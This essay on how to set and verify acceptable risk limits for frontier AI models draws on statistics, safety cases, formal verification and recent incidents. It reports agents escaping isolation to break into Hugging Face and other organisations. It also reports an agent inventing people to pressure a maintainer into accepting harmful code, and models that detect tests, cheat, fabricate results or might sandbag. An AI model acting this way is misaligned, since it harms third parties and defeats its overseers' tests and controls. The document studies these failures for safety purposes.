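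OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but released the other model, although both had got worse at reporting honestly. The release may still have been right, since the released model's omissions may have been rarer or less serious than Astra's dishonesty, and OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. But without a published limit, nobody outside the company can check whether it applied the same standard to both.

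### Who should decide?

Developers know their models best. They can see unpublished test results and withhold a model within days, while a legislature may take years to pass a law. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

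The main objection is that developers profit from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Developers also control the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after it found that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The old framework may well have needed changing, but a company that revises its limits as its models reach them is in effect judging its own compliance. Outsiders also can't insist that a company keep the staff who apply the rules. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

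A decision about release may also come too late. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July hadn't been released, so it put people at risk before any decision about launching it. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that little is known about how they decide to do so. An acceptance criterion therefore has to cover training and internal use as well as release.

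Regulators can hold every company to the same limit on risk. Without a shared limit, a cautious developer may lose customers to a reckless competitor and then use that competitor to justify lowering its own standards. In aviation, the government sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, so passengers don't depend on one manufacturer's opinion of what is safe enough. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a company spokesperson said that governments had an important role in setting safety standards and that policies should apply to the whole industry.

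Regulators usually know less about a model than its developer does, and they may rely on that developer for evidence. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argues that companies largely certify their own systems under the AI Act. A regulator that sets a limit too early could also keep useful models off the market for little benefit.

The public has a claim to a say in the decision because ordinary people bear the risk. The ISO/IEC guide also ties tolerable risk to society's values. Experts have often doubted that the public could take part. In an account of the risks of nuclear power, HSE recalled that many thought the numbers were too difficult for most people, or that people would rather believe there was no risk. HSE disagreed and argued that the public should be told accurately about important industrial risks and how they are controlled.

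Asking the public doesn't by itself produce a numerical risk limit. Braun and colleagues describe a gap between a society's moral ideas and a criterion that engineers can use. They add that how people see a risk depends on more than its size. In an opinion poll, everyone might reject any chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, while most also want medical research that could slightly increase that chance. Ziosi and colleagues mention panels that bring different groups together as one way to set limits. Panel members have time to hear evidence and consider such a conflict, although they still have to represent people who aren't there.

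The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* explains that in British chemical safety, Parliament decides how much risk is acceptable on the public's behalf, with advice from experts and from people who may benefit or be harmed. The Health and Safety Executive enforces the resulting law, and companies have to comply with it. This arrangement suits AI fairly well. Developers know a great deal about how likely a particular model is to cause deaths, but how many deaths a society will risk for a given benefit is a question of values, which they have no better claim to answer than anyone else.

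A chemical plant mostly endangers people who live under the government that licenses it. A general-purpose model released in California can harm people in Kenya or Brazil, who can't vote there and whose own governments may have no influence over the developer. For most harms, those governments can at least restrict the product or make the company pay. They could not do either in time to stop a pandemic, so a country that set the acceptable risk of one would be deciding for everyone else.

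## Can testing or proof show that a general-purpose model is safe enough?

Once there is an acceptable failure rate, someone has to show that a model stays below it. Testing is the obvious way, but the number of trials limits what a test can prove, whether the product is a drug, a valve or a chatbot.

### What a clean run of tests can prove

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a tester runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can work out which value of p would bring that chance down to 5%, using natural logarithms (ln):

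(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were higher, at least 95% of test runs of n trials would have produced a failure. The earlier example of 3,000 patients without a case of liver failure follows the same rule. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

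Ten thousand tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure rate. At that rate, a service that handles 1.2 billion requests a week would fail 360,000 times a week. The true number of failures might also be zero, and the tester can't determine which is the case from these tests.

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years for ten thousand aircraft flying day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded from calculations of this kind that testing cannot establish such a low failure rate for software. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that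 the programs fail independently would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another s hours is roughly:

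t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of running for another 10 hours without one, but only a 50% chance of doing so for another 1,000. To be confident about a much longer period, the engineer needs some other reason to trust the program, such as a simple design.

AI developers have an advantage here because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A large company could run three billion short trials, but nobody can read three billion answers, so other AI models have to grade most of them. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would raise three million false alarms. If the grader can't detect flattery, more trials won't reveal that the model flatters people.

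Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR tried to find the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. That test measured ability, but the same problem arises in a safety test when a model does what the user asked by a method the user would have forbidden.

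### Certifying a low failure rate with fewer trials

Levy and Perl propose a way to estimate very low failure rates without waiting for failures. For a neural network that recognises pedestrians for an automatic braking system, a program makes many slightly altered copies of one picture, for example with more glare or a scratched lens, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, an engineer can calculate how often a score would be high enough for the network to get the picture wrong, even if none was that high in the test.

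Suppose the scores average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network makes a mistake when a score passes 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of passing it is about one in a billion. But the engineer may have made only 1,000 copies, none of which scored above 0.4. The estimate then depends on the scores following the bell curve far beyond the range the engineer has observed.

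The engineer repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. A single limit on risk can also cover several conditions, with each weighted by how common it is on the road. For example, a scratched lens may cause more errors than ordinary camera noise but occur much less often.

Levy and Perl cite two checks of the bell-curve method. On small aircraft-collision networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. In an experiment with random changes to characters in text, it estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. This accuracy would be excellent for comparing two ordinary products, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

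The margin for sampling error is even harder to achieve. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that makes very few assumptions about how the results are spread. The formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples to certify a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence, even if every sample is perfect. The simpler rule for runs without failures requires about 4.6 billion at the same confidence. Levy and Perl use the one-in-a-billion target in their braking example but report no measurements from it. Their framework is more practical for modest limits, such as one failure in 1,000, where Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 million samples.

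### How tests differ from use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. General-purpose models can be sensitive to details that a tester would ignore. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A tester who uses only one format may therefore miss failures that occur in another.

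In July 2026 OpenAI described problems that its tests had missed and that emerged when its own staff used a new model designed for long tasks. It paused that use, turned the failures into new tests, and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real work. The company concluded that a test should match the kind and length of the tasks people give a model. Building tests from failures is good practice, but each test comes only after someone has run into the fault.

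OpenAI makes its tests more like real use by replaying its own programming tasks, as it did with Astra. In an earlier replay, according to Transformer, about one task in 400 led GPT-5.6 Sol to do something a reasonable user would strongly object to. Examples included making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

Trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 200 requests and has a program reword each of them 50 times. If all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the resulting 10,000 trials count as only 200, and the upper bound is 1.5% instead of 0.03%. Wording does affect the answers, so the real figure would lie between these two, and the tester would have to measure it.

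Safeguards can also fail together. A model and a copy that checks its answers, for example, would often make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. The programmers had worked separately but made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task.

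The calculation also fails for attackers, because they don't choose requests at random. Suppose one wording in a million gets a model to explain how to make a poison. A tester who tries 10,000 random wordings has about a 1% chance of finding one. An attacker who learns from each refusal may find one in an afternoon and post it online. If thousands of people then use it, the failure rate rises sharply even though the model hasn't changed.

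Developers therefore attack their own models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that search for bad behaviour, changing the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that stood in the way, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Because the agents look for the worst cases, their results don't give a failure rate. A developer could instead report how much effort went into the search, for example that ten experts failed to get the recipe in 1,000 hours. That would be useful evidence about what an attacker with similar skill and time could do.

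### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a language model may detect signs of a staged situation, such as an implausible file name or a tool that gives inconsistent results, and then act differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but the model may also detect a test without mentioning it.

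In a November 2026 study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings when acting as programming agents. They compared the results with similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. References to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real ones, depending on the model.

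All six models respected the warnings less often when they suspected a test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, though one might expect the opposite. Part of the reason may be that they misunderstood the test, since a model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick has some reason to ignore it. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61% of the time, compared with 23% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

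Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and that six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use. The test was therefore useful for choosing between models, but anyone using it to check whether a model's failure rate was below a fixed limit would have got the wrong answer.

In earlier experiments, evaluation awareness made models look safer. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models not to act covertly, for example by lying or withholding information. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that one of them, o3, went from acting covertly in 13% of tests to 0.4%. But covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, and decreased when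 they added such thoughts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise behaved worse in some tests, including the blackmail scenario, when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of suspecting a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model showed such suspicion about 13% of the time. Even with the internal signs suppressed, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so part of its improvement was probably real.

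If models always behaved well in tests they recognised, a tester could count only the tests they didn't recognise. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 tests but recognises 80% of them. Only 2,000 tests would be informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.15%. But the tester doesn't know the true share, because models don't always write down that they recognise a test. The warnings study showed that tests can also overstate the failure rate, so no single correction works for every test.

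A model could also deliberately do badly on a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises the possibility that a model might hide a dangerous ability so that its developer releases it or monitors it less. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. These possibilities make a low score on a hacking test weaker evidence that a model can't hack.

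More realistic tests help until models can detect the flaws in those tests too. OpenAI says tests that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model can recognize even a replay of a genuine programming task as a test if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. Observing a model in real use largely avoids this problem, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors may miss them. If a safeguard stops the model early, researchers also can't see what it would have done next.

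### What safety benchmarks measure

Companies and researchers often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests with a common scoring method, to compare models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 published safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance, such as biased answers or particular tricks for getting round refusals. Another 33 looked for new examples of familiar risks. Only two were designed to discover behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

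Benchmark designers can't list surprises in advance, so some imbalance is unavoidable. They can at least say what a benchmark leaves out, but they did so for only about a third of the benchmarks in the review. Without that information, a hospital might take a high score as reassurance about a risk that nobody had tested. Yu and colleagues also point out that a model may have seen the test questions during training, so a good score may partly reflect memory.

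The review found that 79% of the benchmarks mainly or only counted passes and failures. Under that scoring, a chatbot that gives workable instructions for a bomb in 0.5% of tests would score better than one that is rude in 2%, although almost anyone would rather use the rude one. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished more serious harms from milder ones, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

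Yu and colleagues also warn against calling the share of failed tests a probability of harm. They suggest adjusting it for how often people make each kind of request:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

In one example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hatred or abuse. These kinds of requests made up 0.05% and 0.14%, respectively, of a collection of real conversations. The model would therefore comply with a harmful request about self-harm in roughly one in 90,000 conversations and with a hateful or abusive one in roughly one in 15,000. The second failure would occur about six times as often, although the refusal rates are similar.

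The adjustment assumes that people phrase their requests much as the testers did. It also measures how often the model complies, not how much harm results, and a single answer about self-harm may do more damage than many insults. Yu and colleagues make the same point about all such scores, noting that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

### Turning evidence into a safety case

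A developer may have test results, monitoring records, a little interpretability research and reports from outside experts, but none of these is enough on its own. A safety case, the kind of structured argument that Janků and colleagues recommended, combines them. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that safety cases could help companies regulate themselves and help governments regulate companies.

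A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot won't give members of the public usable instructions for making a nerve agent. It might divide this into smaller claims: the model refuses such requests, a filter catches most of the harmful answers the model still gives, and nobody can steal the model and remove both protections. The evidence might be that chemists spent 500 hours trying to get the instructions and failed.

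In the argument, the company explains why that evidence supports the claim. It has to give reasons to believe that those chemists were at least as skilled as a likely attacker, that 500 hours was long enough and that the model they tested is the one on sale. A critic can then reject a particular step. If the company had published only the test result, critics would have had to guess at its reasoning.

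Britain first formally required safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, and other dangerous industries have since adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. One proposed safety case, for example, gives evidence but no argument for its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Readers have to work out for themselves why the evidence is sufficient.

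Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that many AI safety cases start too late, when the model is finished and the question is whether to release it. An aircraft engine is safe largely because of decisions its designers made over many years, and firing birds into it near the end is only one of many checks. They say an AI safety case should likewise begin during development and cover choices such as whether to train a model on material about weapons. This would give developers a chance to remove dangers that a late test could only detect.

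People can also write a safety case to confirm what they already believe, which safety engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was a few years old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed serious design flaws, partly because many people assumed an aircraft with about 30 years of service must be safe.

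The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly worries that writing safety cases for AI could distort people's judgement, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who report his view, reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks from the start. Both can be right, because an employee who collects evidence from the start but needs the model to pass will probably still look for evidence in its favour.

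One remedy, suggested by Clymer and colleagues, is to have another team argue that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered such "risk cases" and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither objection makes a hostile review a bad idea. A reviewer who gains from finding a flaw is more likely to find it, which is much the same reason courts hear from both sides.

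In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the work to an earlier stage, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually meet the standard of a full safety case. For now it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

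The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend checking training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating and keeping records that agents can't alter. A live monitor should be able to stop a run before it causes harm. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and halt if the rate passes a set limit. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use inside the company or by the public.

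This partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint about timing, since a model can cause harm while it is still in training. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Outsiders need to be able to read the safety cases to judge their quality.

### Can mathematicians prove that an AI system is safe?

Testing covers only the cases someone has tried, whereas a proof can cover an infinite number of cases at once. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a way to use proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, were among the co-authors. Their approach has three components:

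- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or a proven limit on the chance that it doesn't

The pressure vessel from the start of this discussion makes a simple example. Its valve takes 2 seconds to open after the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. Suppose the world model says that the pressure never rises faster than 0.1 bar a second and falls once the valve is open. The specification says that it must stay below 3 bar. The highest possible pressure is:

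2.6 + (2 × 0.1) = 2.8 bar

The vessel therefore meets its specification, and the engineer doesn't need to test every way the pressure might rise. Proofs about real software work the same way, but they have millions of steps. A small, well-understood program can check each step, so it doesn't matter who or what found the proof. An AI system that nobody trusts could write a controller for the vessel along with a proof that the controller works, and the operator would install it only if the checker accepted the proof.

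Software engineers have proved, on a modest scale, that code meets its specification. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, completed such a proof for about 8,700 lines of code. The project took roughly 20 person-years. The proof assumed, among other things, that the computer's hardware works correctly.

The usual objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has an adequate model of the world. If a chemical reaction actually raised the pressure in the vessel by 0.5 bar a second, the pressure would reach 3.6 bar before the valve opened. The proof would still be logically valid, but it wouldn't apply to the real vessel because its model of the vessel was wrong. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict how a sentence affects a lonely teenager, a chemist or a man who believes his router is sending him messages. No science can do this, and "harm" would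 also need an exact mathematical definition.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can cover a single field, such as power grid operation, and it can include uncertainty by allowing for a range of possible worlds. AI systems could help scientists build it, and people could inspect it. Once the system is running, a monitor could compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller if the two differ. The researchers also point out that engineers who rely on testing make assumptions about the world too, often without stating them.

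This reply works well for systems with a limited job. An engineer who isn't sure about the reaction can assume that the pressure might rise by 0.5 bar a second and set the valve to open at 1.9 bar. The pressure would then reach 2.9 bar at worst, still below the limit. But if the plant normally runs at 2.2 bar, the valve would never close and the plant couldn't operate. A cautious world model would likewise make a chatbot unusable, because almost any answer could harm someone in some circumstances.

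Mathematicians are therefore more likely to prove useful things about the software around a general-purpose model than about its conversations. OpenAI says it now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their isolated computers. Those attempts can reveal a weakness but can't show that none remains. If engineers could prove that the isolating software never lets a message through, the result would hold for every attempt, including those by future models, provided the hardware behaved as assumed. A model could still persuade an employee to carry a file out.

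## What would a usable definition look like for one real system?

A programming agent is a good system for testing a definition of safety, because sealing one off is easier than predicting every conversation a chatbot might have. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run on general-purpose models, but customers use them mainly to write, change and run software. Agents with similar abilities broke into several organisations' computers in 2026, so a definition can also be tested against those incidents.

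The definition below is an illustration, and no developer or regulator has adopted it. It covers a hypothetical agent with internet access that carries out 100 million programming tasks a year.

### A trial definition in eight parts

| Part | Trial definition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One fixed version of the model, with its standing instructions, tools, filters and live monitor. It can open only the customer's project files and connect only to approved websites | Published practice |
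| Harms | Break-ins, damage to the customer's data, false reports about the work, and help with a customer's attack on somebody else | Choice |
| Operating conditions | Programming tasks of up to eight hours, including impossible ones, and web pages with planted instructions, but no security testing | Choice, informed by the 2026 incidents |
| Acceptable rates | A separate limit for each harm | Choice |
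| Evidence | Enough trials for 95% confidence in each rate, with records the agent can't alter | Standard statistics and published guidelines |
| Who checks | An outside auditor appointed by a regulator | Published proposals for audits, but the appointment is a choice |
| When a limit is crossed | Staff stop the agent unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They restart it only with the auditor's approval | OpenAI's published rule for severe alerts, but the auditor's approval is a choice |
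| What ends the claim | A new model version, tool, website permission or standing instruction, a weakened safeguard, or a year without new tests | Published principle, but the list is a choice |

The configuration includes the safeguards because a model's good behaviour isn't enough. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation tells customers not to treat the model's behaviour as a security control. In Claude Code, software outside the model restricts which files and network connections the model can use. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including against planted instructions, but said its safeguards closed the gap in practice.

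The operating conditions include impossible tasks because agents may take greater risks when they get stuck. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The limits for the four harms might be:

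| Harm | Acceptable rate | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into a system or publishes harmful code | 1 in 100 million tasks | The two sets of trials described below |
| It deletes or discloses the customer's data without permission | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 tasks without a case |
| It says it has done work that it hasn't done | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks without a case |
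| It helps a customer attack somebody else | No rate, because attackers don't choose requests at random | Ten specialists fail to get a working attack in 1,000 hours |

The first limit allows about one break-in a year. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 300 million clean trials to demonstrate it directly. Splitting the rate in two makes it easier to test:

break-ins per task = attempts per task × share of attempts that succeed

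If the agent attempts a break-in at most once in 100,000 tasks, and the barriers around it stop all but one attempt in 1,000, then a break-in succeeds at most once in 100 million tasks. To support both limits, the developer needs 300,000 ordinary tasks without an attempt and 3,000 staged attempts that all fail. Each result gives 95% confidence in its own limit, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The testing is a lot of work, but the scale isn't absurd, since Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs.

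The multiplication is valid only if agents inclined to attempt a break-in are no better than others at getting past the barriers. This is doubtful, because persistence probably makes an agent both more likely to try and more likely to succeed. The staged attempts should therefore use the most persistent agents available and let them work together.

Current agents might exceed the limit on data damage. GPT-5.6 Sol did something seriously objectionable in about one in 400 of OpenAI's replayed tasks. If just one in 20 of those cases involved lost or leaked data, the rate would be one in 8,000, which is above the limit.

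Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. They regard the first level as the best of current practice. The trial definition requires the second level for its outside check, which means auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but nobody can yet carry out a third- or fourth-level audit.

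### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The agents got past those restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents joined even though they knew it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so roughly 1–4% took part. The trial definition allows attempts in only 0.001% of tasks.

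The trial definition, as written, doesn't cover this system, so the system would not have counted as unsafe under it. The agents were doing security tests without the product's safeguards, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Each configuration in which an agent can act therefore needs its own claim, including those a developer uses only for training and testing.

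If OpenAI had applied the same limits to its test set-up, it would have had to call the system unsafe beforehand. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
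- On 5 July, staff found that somebody had taken control of an internal software server, and they withdrew the agents' access to it.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, and within a day agents were on the internet again.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems, and the next day it connected this with Hugging Face.

The takeover of the server was a break-in, even though OpenAI owned it. Under the trial definition, the tests could not have resumed on 7 July without an auditor's approval. The forbidden internet access in May showed that the set-up wasn't what OpenAI thought it was, so it should have led to a stop six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

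A written rule might have helped because the information didn't reach the right people. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff don't need to understand an agent's motives to see that it has reached the internet during a test where internet access is forbidden. But no definition can guarantee that somebody will report what they see.

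OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than 100-fold. This is good evidence that the configuration matters, but a relative improvement doesn't show whether a product meets a limit. A hundredfold drop from 5% leaves one attempt in 2,000 tasks, which would fail the trial limit, while the same drop from 0.05% leaves one in 200,000, which would pass.

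The outside investigation also shows what an auditor would need. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove private information from their report. They say that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The records were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to help analyse them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

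Wijk and colleagues also admit considering whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. An auditor appointed by a regulator wouldn't need an invitation. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace such incidents to their causes, which could take weeks or months. Requiring an auditor's approval to restart could therefore be expensive, although METR suggests a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

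### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed its break-in.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, after persuading itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

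Under the trial definition as written, these systems would not have counted as unsafe, because the tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. An auditor could check that claim using the staged attempts in the trial definition.

If a separate claim had covered the tests, checking the configuration could have shown that the claim was void before the first run. An engineer could have tried to open an outside website from the test machine and found that the set-up didn't match its description. Without such a check, the definition would have identified the system as unsafe only afterwards, as Anthropic's own review did.

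Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about 4 in 100,000. The 95% interval is 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000, so even the lower end exceeds the trial limit of one attempt in 100,000. The true rate of attempts may be higher, because Anthropic counted only runs in which the model got in. The interval assumes that the runs are independent, although four of the six break-ins involved the same test and company.

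Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but it makes no difference to an organisation whose data an agent has taken. The trial definition therefore counts what the agent did, regardless of what it believed about its surroundings.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations online. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

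The observed rate is:

10 ÷ 122 ≈ 8.2%

An exact 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. If the true rate were 4.0%, a result of 10 or more would occur only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 14.6%, a result of 10 or fewer would be equally unlikely. The models also differed:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
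| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

These intervals are probably too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and reused.

AISI had also turned off the filters that normally block hacking and had deliberately allowed internet access, so 8.2% isn't an estimate for any product on sale. Under the trial definition as written, the system would not have counted as unsafe. But if AISI had needed a claim for the exercise itself, it would not have had a valid one when the runs began, because each new model would have ended the old claim. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

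A missing claim doesn't establish that a system is unsafe, but a small pilot probably would have. AISI could have run the exercise 30 times on a closed network with imitation websites. If the true rate was 8.2% and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing at least one such action was:

1 − (1 − 0.082)³⁰ ≈ 92%

The agents might have behaved differently if they had recognised the imitation. Without the pilot, anyone applying the definition would have identified the problem only after AISI's security team had noticed the data leaving.

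Both organisations tested Mythos 5, but AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's. AISI counted attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. AISI also gave its agents internet access and set an unusually hard exercise. A mistake in some prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve it without going beyond the intended task. A rate for Mythos 5 therefore means little without the test conditions.

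### What a system card asserts

Developers usually publish their safety evidence in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers a model that customers can use as a programming agent. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Testers can learn more about the model this way, but customers use a different configuration.

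The agent results in the card's summary mostly compare Opus 5.5 with other models. On every test of planted instructions that Anthropic reports, it did about as well as Opus 5 or better. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. These results help a customer choose between models, but they don't show whether any model is good enough. A model that obeyed one planted instruction in 51 would count as an improvement over one that obeyed one in 50, even if both rates were too high.

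Lee and colleagues see a similar weakness in many AI safety arguments, which compare a new system with an existing one that nobody formally certified. The comparison is even less reliable if newer models recognise more often that they are being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so takes GPT-6.2 Astra's scores, which are similar to GPT-6 Astra's, as a sign that developers are losing ground.

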